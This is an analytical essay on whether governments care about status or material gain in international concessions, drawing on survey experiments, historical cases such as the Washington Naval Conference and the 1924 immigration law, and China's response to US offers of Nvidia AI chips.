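Japanese citizens reacted differently to a threat. In *To war or not to war*, Nguyen Cao asked 1,905 people in Japan in December 2021 to imagine that China had seized one of the disputed Senkaku Islands and that their government had talked tough and then backed down. Approval was 15 percentage points higher if the government cited a Chinese threat of war than if it gave no reason, and 17 points higher if it cited the likely casualties. Taking China to an international court or asking the UN to mediate raised approval most. Only citing a threat of Chinese economic sanctions made no clear difference.

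Yielding to a military threat thus lowered approval in one country and raised it in the other. The threat came from China in the Japanese study and from a third country in the Chinese study, and Japan also has a strong pacifist tradition. Whatever the reason for the difference, an observer cannot assume that every public sees yielding to a threat as humiliating.

During the US–China trade war, Kai Quek and John Koo tested ways for Beijing to present a climbdown as a victory. According to a summary on HKU's *Faculty members* page, some of these descriptions reduced public disapproval of backing down, but they could work less well when Washington described its own conduct in the same way, even if Washington had given in. A boastful American press release could therefore undermine a face-saving concession that Chinese negotiators had accepted in private.

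Another of Quek's studies, with Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago, found that in Japan good explanations reduced the damage a government suffered at home from backing down, but generally did not repair its reputation abroad. A face-saving formula may therefore be enough for a leader who fears the public but useless to one who fears looking weak to a rival.

More recent polling suggests that Chinese citizens want equal treatment, but it doesn't show what they would concede in return for respect alone. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports a survey of 2,506 adults in mainland China that found being treated as an equal by Washington was a key interest. The respondents also thought that a trade conflict would hurt both countries, so they had a material reason to negotiate as well. In China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment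 of Neighbors* (2026), more people supported than opposed negotiating over China's claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States, which is a security inducement.

### Japan and the American immigration law of 1924

Surveys cannot show what governments do when their rank is actually at stake. In 1924 the United States withdrew a mark of equality from Japan but changed Japan's material position very little, which was nearly the reverse of an equal-status offer. Until then, under the Gentlemen's Agreement of 1907–8, the Japanese government had itself stopped most labourers from leaving for the United States, and Washington had refrained from excluding Japanese by law. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes acknowledged Japan's undertakings in *The Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Hanihara)*. By the ambassador's figures,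 Japanese arrivals had exceeded departures by fewer than 600 people a year.

Congress proposed to exclude all "aliens ineligible to citizenship". Earlier laws already kept out most other Asians, so in practice the clause excluded the Japanese. Hughes wanted Congress to give Japan a quota like other countries, which he estimated would admit 246 people a year. The formula in the final law would have given Japan 100. President Coolidge signed the law under protest. *Congress and Japan*, a pro-exclusion pamphlet by the California Joint Immigration Committee, records Coolidge's view that a treaty or a quota would have kept the Japanese out just as effectively without offending Japan.

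Japan's objection was almost entirely about how it was treated. Masanao Hanihara, the ambassador, wrote that exclusion would "seriously offend the just pride of a friendly nation", according to Time's *National Affairs*. *New Immigration Law and the Exclusion of Japanese*, a legal article from the same year, notes that he did not dispute America's right to control immigration and asked only for the consideration one nation ordinarily gives "to the self-respect of another". He wrote that it did not matter to Japan whether a few hundred or a few thousand Japanese could enter, as long as national feelings were not involved.

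Few governments have come so close to applying the compensation test to themselves. But Hanihara had a reason to play down the numbers, since many Americans feared mass immigration from Japan. His note also warned of "grave consequences", which senators called a veiled threat. In a second letter, which Time printed, he denied that he had meant a threat, but Congress passed the exclusion clause by large majorities.

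Material interest does not explain the protest well. Japanese residents were worried about state laws that stopped them from owning farmland, but an equal quota would have left those laws in place. Fairness is a more serious alternative, because Japan complained of racial discrimination. In a memorandum of protest that the U.S. State Department later published, Japan objected in particular that Congress had aimed the distinction essentially at Japanese. But Japan seems to have objected less to discrimination in general than to being subjected to it, since it restricted the entry of Chinese labourers itself and had not made a comparable protest when the United States excluded them.

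In a reply to Hanihara that June, also published by the U.S. State Department, Hughes recalled Coolidge's statement that the clause implied no change in America's friendship for Japan, but the law stayed the same. According to the Press Association's *In Friendly Terms*, the Japanese cabinet judged the answer unsatisfactory and reserved the right to raise the matter again. Japan had asked for equal treatment and Hughes had only expressed friendship, so the episode is not an example of an equal-status offer failing.

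A change of government cannot explain the protest either. One Japanese cabinet made it in the spring, and a cabinet from rival parties continued it after taking office in June. Neither gave up much to do so. People planned protest meetings across the country for 1 July, the day the law took effect, and the Evening Post's *Japan and the Nations* (1924) reported that the cabinet had decided to show more friendship to other Asian peoples. But Kijūrō Shidehara, the new foreign minister, went on cooperating with the United States. The case is good evidence that Japan had a status grievance, but it does little to show that the grievance governed its policy.

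The American side of the dispute also shows why equal-status offers are rare. The president and the secretary of state both preferred terms that would have let Japan save face while conceding almost nothing, but Congress overruled them. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* suggests that states often refuse status for domestic political reasons, and that analysts may underestimate this. A foreign government could easily mistake a quarrel between Congress and the White House for a deliberate national insult.

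### Equality of rights for Germany, 1932–33

Germany received an offer of equality in principle in 1932. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men and forbidden it tanks and military aircraft, while its neighbours kept theirs. Germany withdrew from the Disarmament Conference in Geneva that year over this inequality. On 11 December, Britain, France, Italy and the United States agreed with Germany on a declaration, without numbers or dates, that the conference should aim to give it "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations".

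Germany agreed to return to the conference. This may have been a success for symbolic equality, since Germany had not gained one soldier, but equal rights also had material value. They would require the other powers to disarm or let Germany rearm, and the German army had already drawn up plans to expand. Chancellor Kurt von Schleicher, who was also defence minister, could have welcomed the declaration because he cared about Germany's rank or because he wanted a larger army.

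Seven weeks later Hitler replaced him. In February 1933 Hitler told his generals and ministers that rebuilding the armed forces came before everything else. Negotiations continued, and in March Britain proposed that Germany, France, Italy and Poland each have an army of 200,000 men in Europe. By October the British, French and Americans wanted a trial period of about four years first, in which Germany would accept supervision and its neighbours would not yet have to disarm. On 14 October Hitler announced that Germany was leaving the conference and the League of Nations, and accused the other powers of denying it honour and equality.

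The change of government explains more of Germany's decision to withdraw than distrust of the offer does, because Hitler wanted a much larger army than any agreement was likely to allow. Distrust is still a plausible motive. Ten months after the declaration, Germany was still waiting for equality, and the trial period would have postponed it again, so a German government that cared only about rank might well have walked out too. The trial period also gave Hitler a respectable excuse to leave. His dictatorship, which had banned every other party, then asked voters to approve the withdrawal, and officially 95% did.

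The episode is therefore weak evidence of what real equality would have achieved. Schleicher accepted a promise that might have led to rearmament, and Hitler rejected terms that would have delayed it. A government that put no weight on status could have made both choices.

### Naval parity for Japan, 1934–36

Britain came nearest to a purely symbolic offer in its naval talks with Japan. The treaty from the Washington Conference of 1921–22 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. When the three governments met in London in autumn 1934 to discuss a replacement, Japan asked for the same maximum tonnage for all three fleets.

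Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, explored a compromise in which the powers would recognise Japan's equal national status and each would then declare its own building programme. They would settle the programmes in advance so that Japan's fleet remained smaller. In the model's terms, R would rise while S stayed roughly the same.

Japan insisted on the common upper limit. On 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it left the next naval conference after the other powers again rejected its demand.

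One could conclude that Japan cared about ships rather than rank. Its naval staff had a strong material interest in escaping the treaty. That October it had asked for designs for what became the Yamato class, battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. Japanese planners also believed that a fleet only 60% as large as the American one could not safely defend the western Pacific, so a declaration of equality that preserved the smaller fleet would not have solved their problem.

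Concern for status could also explain the refusal. Under Simon's formula, Japan would have been declared equal but left with fewer ships, which a proud government might have found more insulting than the old ratio. If Japan wanted standing, it needed the right to an equal fleet. Material interest also explains the refusal less well than it first appears to, because without a treaty the United States could build far more ships than Japan. Some Japanese officers understood this danger well, including Isoroku Yamamoto, who represented the navy in London.

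The change of government in July 1934 explains little, since the new prime minister, Admiral Keisuke Okada, had supported the previous naval treaty. A change inside the navy mattered more. Over the preceding two years, opponents of the treaties had pushed many of the treaties' supporters into retirement. Distrust may also have contributed, because the American delegation disliked Simon's idea and Britain could not deliver American recognition by itself.

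The order of events weakens the test further. The Japanese cabinet had decided in September to end the Washington treaty, weeks before Simon suggested his compromise. To succeed, his offer had to reverse a decision the navy had already won, which is much harder than influencing one that is still open. An observer who had seen the cabinet's papers would have expected Japan to refuse whatever its motive was, so the refusal is only slight evidence against a status motive.

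## What governments say in public and seek in private

An observer who knew what officials said in private could tell a real status grievance from one performed for the public. A government that complains of humiliation only to please its own public has little reason to continue in private, where its negotiators should instead ask for chips, licences or lower tariffs. If they still ask for equal treatment there, they probably want it.

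Even in a closed room, a negotiator usually has an audience, contrary to what this argument assumes. Colleagues are present, and one of them will write a report for the capital. A diplomat who fears looking soft may sound angrier in that report than he did at the table.

Officials also bargain in private. One who wants more export licences may pretend to be insulted to get them. Another may feel insulted but ask for licences because the other side can't easily grant respect. A list of purely material demands is therefore weaker evidence of economic or security motives than it looks. Private talk of rank doesn't always mean a deep grievance either. *Status Dilemmas and Interstate Conflict* suggests that some states clash over status although they would be satisfied with their rank if they could estimate it accurately. Such a state might raise the subject in private only to find out where it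 stands.

Outsiders usually learn about private talks from someone who has chosen what to pass on. Suppose a Chinese negotiator makes eight requests, four about chips and four about how Washington treats China. An American official tells a reporter about three of the chip requests and one of the others, because chips make a better story. Readers would conclude that three-quarters of China's requests were about material interests, when only half were.

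### The Washington Conference of 1921–22

Japan's private position at the Washington naval conference is unusually well documented. American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams during the talks, and historians have since studied the Japanese navy's records.

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. Naval construction was taking as much as a third of Japan's national budget, according to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985). On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the three powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), scrap many they had, and fix their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6, which would give Japan 60% of the American tonnage.

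The Japanese navy had a military reason for wanting 70% of the American tonnage. Sadao Asada explains in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that its planners expected an American fleet crossing the Pacific to need at least 50% more strength than the defenders. If Japan had 70%, the American fleet would be only 43% stronger (100 ÷ 70 = 1.43). At 60%, it would be 67% stronger (100 ÷ 60 = 1.67), and Japan could expect to lose.

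Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, headed the Japanese delegation, and Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to him, was its chief naval expert. The table shows what Japanese officials said about the ratio and to whom.

| Date in 1921 | Who was speaking to whom | Share of American tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | A naval committee to Tomosaburo | At least 70% |
| 12 November | Nobody: Tomosaburo makes up his own mind | 60% |
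| 16 November | The delegation to Tokyo, in code | 70% |
| 17 November, afternoon | Tomosaburo to the press | 70%, as an absolute necessity |
| 17 November, a few hours later | Tomosaburo to the press | "Slightly greater than" 60% |
| 19 November | Tokyo to the delegation, in code | 70% to 75% |
| 28 November | Tokyo to the delegation, in code | 60%, if the Americans insist |

Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office in New York decoded the last of these messages on 2 December. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a US National Security Agency history, Yardley considered it the most important telegram his office ever handled. Tokyo wrote that it wished to avoid a clash with Britain and especially with America. In the translation Yardley published in 1931, Tokyo told the delegates to try for 65% first. If they had to accept 60%, they should seek a guarantee that the powers would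 reduce their Pacific defences or at least leave them as they were. Hughes held out for 60%, and Japan accepted it in the second week of December.

The telegrams may not have changed the result. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, points out that Britain and the United States both wanted the 60% ratio and had strong bargaining positions, and that the *New York Times* guessed how far Japan would go. Markle thinks the decoded messages mostly confirmed a plan Hughes had already made. The American ambassador in Tokyo was also advising Hughes that he didn't need to concede much.

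### Three levels of private position

The gap between 70% and 60% is good evidence that Japan was asking for more than it would accept, but much weaker evidence of why it wanted the ships. People can ask for more than they will accept even when pride is not involved, as when they sell a used car.

The private position was sometimes the firmer one. On 17 November Tomosaburo told reporters that Japan wanted slightly more than 60%, but two days later Tokyo secretly instructed him to get at least 70%. Those instructions were also firmer than his own view, since he had decided on hearing Hughes's speech that Japan would have to accept. None of the coded telegrams sent up to 19 November revealed that decision.

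Private documents can also mislead a reader who doesn't know their background. Markle infers from the telegrams that the demand for 70% began with the delegation in Washington and was not a fixed part of Japanese defence policy, but the naval records Asada used show that the navy had treated 70% as a strategic necessity since 1907. British codebreakers could read the same Japanese codes but learned little, because the key instructions crossed the Pacific on cables that Britain could not tap.

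### What Japan received in return

Japan accepted the ratio in exchange for two concessions. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific possessions, including Guam and the Philippines. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

The promise about fortifications had mainly material value. Without strong bases near Japan, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from its dockyards, and that disadvantage made up for much of the difference between 60% and 70%. Tomosaburo thought the bases mattered more than small changes in the ratio. Washington gave up little by making the promise, because leading senators had said that Congress would not pay for the fortifications anyway. The promise also helped the Japanese government save face. Tokyo's telegram of 28 November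 asked the delegates to make clear that Japan was accepting 60% because of the limits on Pacific defences, so that the lower ratio would look like one side of a bargain.

In the case of the *Mutsu*, pride probably explains more of Japan's insistence than strategy does. The ship was one of the most powerful afloat, but Japan's rivals received compensation for it. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, the final treaty allowed five more battleships than Hughes had first proposed: the *Mutsu*, two American ships and two British ones. Hughes's plan would have left each navy with one recently completed ship. The treaty left Japan with two of the newest ships and the United States and Britain with three each, so saving the *Mutsu* gained Japan nothing in modern battleships relative to its rivals.

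Overall, the treaty served Japan's material interests well. Tomosaburo saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Ferris judges that Japan did better in naval terms than either Britain or the United States. It scrapped the fewest ships, and it would have fallen much further behind in an unrestricted race. Because Congress was slow to build the ships the treaty allowed, the real ratio of American, British and Japanese strength moved from 5:5:3 to nearly 4:5:3.

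Hughes tried to keep rank out of the argument. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* reproduces a telegram in which he told his ambassador, "We have not selected a ratio for Japan". He said he had only measured the fleets as they stood, and that an exact count would have given Japan closer to 50%. The rule applied to everyone equally, but it also made the existing ranking permanent.

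### Humiliation behind closed doors

Kato Tomosaburo's statement to the press justified Japan's claim by its geographical position. Inside the delegation, Kato Kanji spoke of "unbearable humiliation" and of an "unequal treaty" that the Americans were dictating. He believed that a sovereign nation had a right to parity and that 70% was already a concession. The delegates' choice of language was almost the reverse of what we would expect if humiliation language were meant for the public.

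When Tomosaburo overruled him, Kanji went behind his back and ordered the telegraph officer to send his dissent to the Naval General Staff. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, someone saw him in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now". He was hardly performing for the Japanese public, though he had an audience of fellow officers, some of whom became his political followers. He also believed that Japan would lose a war at the 60% ratio. Tomosaburo, listening to the same negotiations, cabled home that the idea of Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy.

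The Japanese government therefore had both a strong status grievance and a material calculation, and it acted on the calculation because Tomosaburo was in charge. By the time he died in August 1923, the navy and army staffs had revised Japan's defence policy to name the United States as the chief hypothetical enemy. Kanji's faction later helped to push Japan towards the demand for naval parity that ended the treaty. An American who had relied on the telegram of 28 November would have understood Japan's policy in 1921 but badly underestimated the resentment behind it.

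### Unfair offers that nobody else will know about

Kanji's case leaves open whether people resent a slight when there is no audience. Psychologists have studied this with the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game in which the person who proposed the split keeps his share even if the other player refuses the offer. A player who refuses therefore loses money without punishing anyone. In a private version, the proposer never learns of the refusal.

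*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 60–70% of players rejected unfair offers in the ordinary ultimatum game and 30–40% in the impunity game. The rate was similar in the private version of the impunity game. But the experimenters collected each player's sealed envelope and handed it back, so players may have felt that someone knew what they had chosen.

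*Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2012) removed that possibility. At a university in Hefei, China, each student took an envelope holding two yuan and a note saying that another person had kept eight. The student went alone into a cubicle, took the money or left it, sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. The students did not know that the researchers had invented the other person.

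| Who would know about a refusal | Share who refused 2 yuan out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The proposer and an experimenter | 59.2% |
| An experimenter only | 58.3% |
| The proposer only | 52.6% |
| Nobody | 31.3% |

Refusals fell by nearly half when they were private, so having an audience matters. But 26 of the 83 students in the last group still gave up money to make a point that no one else would know about.

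Some of those who refused may not have felt slighted. When Ma and colleagues asked the students about other splits in a questionnaire, 35.9% said they would refuse two yuan out of ten with complete privacy, but 23.9% said they would refuse eight, which is hardly an insulting offer. Much of the refusal may therefore come from a dislike of unequal splits in either direction, or from careless answers, and a smaller part from resentment at getting the smaller share.

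*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) reports a more recent Dutch experiment with far fewer refusals. Over 48 rounds, players were offered half or a fifth of the money. They rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game, where the proposer would not find out. Each offer may have felt less personal to the Dutch players because they made dozens of decisions about points, while the students in Hefei made one decision about real cash in an envelope.

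The Dutch players nevertheless said they were angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they nearly always accepted them. People can resent an offer and still take the money because they see no use in refusing. A government that quietly accepts chips on demeaning terms may be doing the same.

The games involved small sums and measured reactions to unfairness rather than to rank. They still undermine the idea that people resent a slight only when others see it. A complaint made in public but not in private may have been a performance, or whoever made it may have seen no point in repeating it.

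### Johnston's audience test

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who co-wrote the study of Chinese leaders backing down, looked for behaviour that changes when more people are watching, rather than for what persists in private. His book *Social States* (2008) applies this approach to China's arms-control diplomacy in the 1980s and 1990s.

Johnston takes a case in which China agreed to limit its own power and checks whether anyone paid it to agree or threatened to punish it for refusing. If nobody did, he asks whether China's position changed as more states joined the other side, since a government that cares about its image should hold out while others do and give way when it risks standing alone. He also looks at how Chinese officials argued for the change among themselves.

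Johnston's main example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states negotiated in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. China had a good military reason to stay out. It had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in knowledge. Chinese negotiators at first demanded an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and resisted inspections based on other countries' intelligence, but they gave up most of these demands as agreement spread among the other states. China held its last test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September. Johnston found that Chinese specialists said China signed largely because staying out of a treaty that most of the world supported would damage its image.

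Side payments were not entirely absent. Japan had frozen most of its grant aid to China in 1995 because of China's nuclear tests, although the sums were small for an economy of China's size. China may also have finished the tests it needed most. It has never ratified the treaty, which somewhat limits what it gave up by signing.

More than a hundred states signed the ban on anti-personnel landmines in Ottawa in 1997, but China did not. The audience was large, but the United States, Russia and India also stayed out, so China did not risk being the only major power to refuse. This fits Johnston's account, though China's long land borders also gave it a military reason to keep its mines.

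Johnston's test detects concern for image, which is closer to prestige than to rank. It can also miss a grievance like Kato Kanji's, which did not depend on world opinion. But an observer can apply it without secret documents, by comparing what a government does in forums of different sizes.

In September 2024, China declined to endorse a document on military AI that about sixty governments supported at a conference in Seoul. The document called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If China had acted mainly to avoid standing out, it would more likely have agreed in Seoul, where many more governments were involved. Xi may have preferred to settle the matter with the American president as an equal, which would suggest a concern for status. But the Seoul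 document also covered many other military uses of AI, so China may have objected to other parts of it.

### The request for high-bandwidth memory

The Chinese ministries' public replies on AI chip controls contain little talk of humiliation, so there is little of it to fade in private. It would be more revealing to find that officials who discuss supply chains in public complain in private about China's rank.

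The best-known report of a private Chinese request points to material interest. On 10 August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the United States, as part of a trade deal, to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also reported that the Chinese side had raised the subject in trade talks with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

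The request was for a specific type of memory that few members of the public had heard of. A government seeking a symbolic victory would probably have chosen something more visible. Huawei and other Chinese companies can design AI chips, but they have struggled to get enough of this memory to make them in large numbers. Easing the controls on it would therefore have helped China produce its own chips and depend less on American ones.

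That makes the request evidence of both economic and security interest, and it is hard to say which mattered more. It does not quite rule out status, since a government that wanted the prestige of a Chinese-made AI chip would also need the memory.

The story also reached the public through several people, each of whom may have had a purpose. Chinese officials who talk to think-tank experts in Washington expect their remarks to be passed on, so the request was more an indirect message than a secret. The report appeared two days before a tariff truce was due to expire, when Beijing had a reason to make its demands known. Americans who wanted to keep the controls also had a reason to repeat the request, since it suggested that the controls were hurting China. The report could still be true, but the same interests would have made a Chinese complaint about disrespect less likely to reach a newspaper.

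### Other accounts of closed talks

Accounts of other meetings also mention mostly material demands. In June 2025 Reuters, citing people briefed on trade talks in London, reported that Chinese negotiators seemed to be linking exports of rare-earth magnets for military use to American limits on advanced AI chips. In May 2024 the two governments held a closed meeting in Geneva on the risks of AI, and neither published a transcript. In its official summary, China said its delegates had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, while the United States emphasised China's misuse of the technology in its own summary.

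Named sources can be just as partial as anonymous ones. In October 2025 Bessent publicly called a senior Chinese trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, "unhinged" and said Li had threatened to cause global chaos if the United States charged fees on Chinese ships. China's commerce ministry replied that the American account seriously distorted the facts. Li's remarks might look like wounded pride to someone who believed Bessent, but like an ordinary warning of retaliation to someone who believed the ministry. Other leaks from that summer, which described Chinese leaders as offended by American remarks about chip sales, need the same caution.

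The terms a government finally accepts are harder to distort than its statements. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths. Neither government announced any relief on high-bandwidth memory. The concessions on both sides were material, but the presidents also met in person, and an outsider cannot tell whether Beijing would have accepted the same terms without the meeting.

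An observer can still rank these kinds of evidence. Secret instructions to a negotiator deserve the most weight, because a government gains little by deceiving the person who must carry out its orders. Reports that negotiators send home deserve less, because their writers want to look good. Leaks deserve the least, and several stories that rest on the same source count as one. For AI controls, outsiders have almost no secret instructions or negotiators' reports.

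### How feelings about China affect the reading

Even an accurate account of private talks has to be interpreted, and the observer's own feelings may affect the interpretation. In a 2022 survey reported in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings*, Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) asked 13,051 people in 11 countries, including Japan, India and New Zealand, to imagine a deadly accident between Chinese forces and their own country's. In the scenario, China demanded the arrest of their country's commander and threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, military force. Participants read that the threats were private and that no news had reached the public. They then estimated how likely China was to carry out the threats.

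| Average estimate that China would… | People with cold feelings towards China | People with warm feelings towards China |
|---|---|---|
| Use force | 68.1% | 61.3% |
| Impose serious economic punishment | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| Eventually back down | 41.1% | 55.1% |

People who disliked China took its private threats more seriously. Feelings about China predicted the answers about as well as beliefs about its strength did. People who considered China militarily strong put the chance that it would use force at 65.5%, compared with 59.8% among everyone else. People in countries that China had used force against did not give higher estimates than the others.

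The survey cannot show that dislike caused the higher estimates, since some people may dislike China because they already think it stubborn. It surveyed ordinary citizens, and professional analysts may judge better. It also asked how determined China was, not why, and a question about motive could produce a different bias. Still, an analyst who expects Beijing to be unyielding could read a request for memory chips as the start of a hard bargain, while a more sympathetic colleague could read it as an offer to settle.

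Analysts could check their judgments for bias by removing the countries' names from an account of closed talks and asking people with different views of China to classify each demand as economic, security or status. If they disagreed about a demand before seeing the names, the account would be too vague to show the motive. If they disagreed only after seeing the names, their feelings about the countries would be the more likely cause.

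## China's response to the offer of Nvidia H20 and H200 chips

Washington has twice offered China Nvidia chips it had previously withheld, and Beijing has kept most of them out. The H20 went back on sale in July 2025, when the American commerce secretary made remarks that some Chinese leaders reportedly found insulting. That December, President Trump offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Beijing waited seven months before telling companies they could buy any H200s, and then allowed only limited numbers. If the insult had been Beijing's main objection, the better offer should have ended most of its resistance.

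| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington blocks sales of the H20 to China |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that Washington will let it sell the H20 again |
| 15 July 2025 | Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, describes what China can buy as "fourth best" |
| 31 July 2025 | Chinese regulators summon Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 |
| August 2025 | Newspapers report that regulators have told large companies to stop ordering the H20 |
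| December 2025 | Trump permits sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| July 2026 | Chinese officials tell several companies that they may buy limited numbers of H200s |
| September 2026 | China's industry ministry reportedly intends to approve purchases of a weaker card, the RTX Pro 5500 |
| November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval |

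There are three main explanations for Beijing's behaviour. Its leaders may have taken offence, which would be a status grievance. They may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, mainly an economic interest. Or they may have feared that Washington would cut off or sabotage the chips, which is a security interest.

### What Lutnick said and who took offence

Lutnick told CNBC that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best products. He said the aim was for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, both the chips and the software that runs on them. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, he also said the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own". Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* connects the word "addicted" with the Opium Wars, which began China's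 century of humiliation.

The claim that these remarks affected Chinese policy comes from an August 2025 *Financial Times* report by Zijing Wu and Cheng Leng. Arpu's *The Lutnick Insult* quotes the report's central sentence, which cites "two people with knowledge of the latest regulatory decision-making". Those two unnamed people are the source both for the claim that some of China's senior leaders found the remarks insulting and for the claim that this led policymakers to look for ways to restrict purchases. Someone who knew how a regulator drafted its instructions might know about the leaders' feelings only from hearsay.

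Many outlets repeated the story without adding evidence. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* says "senior Chinese executives" took offence, instead of senior leaders, which would attribute the offence to companies rather than the government.

The story may also have suited Beijing. Arpu describes the H20's return as part of a bargain in which China resumed exports of some rare earths. Officials who then discouraged purchases might have preferred to blame Lutnick's insult than admit they were protecting Huawei. But regulators publicly objected to the H20 on security grounds, so they were not using the insult to rally the public.

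Even if the leaders were angry, they may have had two different objections. "Fourth best" is a comment on China's rank, while "addicted" describes a plan to make China dependent, which a government could oppose for security reasons alone. Neither can have surprised Chinese officials much. Arpu points out that they already knew the H20 was not Nvidia's best chip, and Nvidia's chief executive had argued publicly for keeping Chinese developers on American technology. But a cabinet member boasting about it on television was new. That favours the offence explanation, although the boast also gave a useful quotation to any Chinese official who already wanted to exclude Nvidia.

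### The alleged backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or get information from it. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, told Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and hand over documents. Citing unnamed American experts, the agency claimed that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

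The agency had some grounds for concern. In May 2025, two months before Lutnick's interview, two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling. The bill had not advanced by the time of the summons, and it was not evidence that the H20 contained such mechanisms. Still, Chinese regulators could have acted out of this concern even if they had not felt insulted.

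Later decisions make it doubtful that sabotage was the main fear. Several major Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026, according to a source cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If the Chinese government had been convinced that Nvidia could switch off its chips, it probably would not have let its largest companies install them. Either the security review reassured officials, or they thought the risk was tolerable for a small number of chips.

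A fear that Washington would cut off the supply of chips was better founded, since it had done so in April 2025. But chips keep working for years after delivery, so a government worried only about an embargo would have imported as many as it could while sales were allowed, whereas Beijing limited imports.

Beijing could refuse the chips for fear of becoming dependent on Nvidia's software. The more programs developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, the harder it becomes to move to Huawei's chips. Each company that stays with Nvidia also deprives a Chinese chipmaker of sales that could fund a better product. Protecting chipmakers and escaping dependence therefore lead to much the same policy, and Beijing may well protect chipmakers partly to escape dependence.

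### Seven months without the H200

The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, so calling it fourth-best would be an exaggeration. Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May 2026 that the company had not yet earned any revenue from the chip in China, and that she did not know whether Beijing would let any in. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the American export control office, told Congress that shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong were "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

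The delay counts against offence as the main motive but does not rule it out. The H200 offer was better than the H20 offer, but it still did not treat China as an equal. Washington kept the newer Blackwell chips from China, and Trump had said publicly that the United States would not give them to other people. Washington also took a share of the proceeds, and a proud government could have objected to paying its rival. Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15% of its Chinese revenue from the H20. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington charged a 25% tariff on H200 chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China.

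Beijing might also have been waiting for better chips. After it discouraged purchases of the H20, Washington offered the much better H200 within five months. But if Beijing then refused the H200 to get Blackwell chips, it had little reason to start approving H200 purchases in July 2026, when Washington had not offered Blackwell.

Under the earlier model of access and recognition, the second offer raised access a great deal and recognition a little. Beijing's response changed slowly and only partially. This makes more sense if imported chips also had a drawback for the government, delaying the growth of China's own industry, than if access to them were simply a gain, as the model's example assumed.

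### Training on Nvidia chips, inference on Chinese ones

The conditions Beijing attached to its approvals are better evidence of its aims than the delay. Companies had to say how many H200s they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), based on a report by the technology publication The Information. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, adds that they had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The government wanted them to use the H200s for training and prioritise Chinese processors for inference. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, while a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell processors.

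Asking whether a Chinese chip could do the job makes sense if the government wants to save as many orders as possible for Chinese chipmakers while letting AI developers import what they cannot get at home. An official who had taken offence at the seller would have no reason to ask. Developers most need imports for training. DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

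The same reasoning can explain why Beijing resisted the H20, even though that chip was too weak to threaten Chinese companies at the top of the market. The H20's fast memory suits it to inference, so it competed with Chinese chips in the work they did best, whereas the H200 filled a gap. Offence would also explain a warmer reception for the H200, the higher-ranked chip, but not a rule about what companies may use it for.

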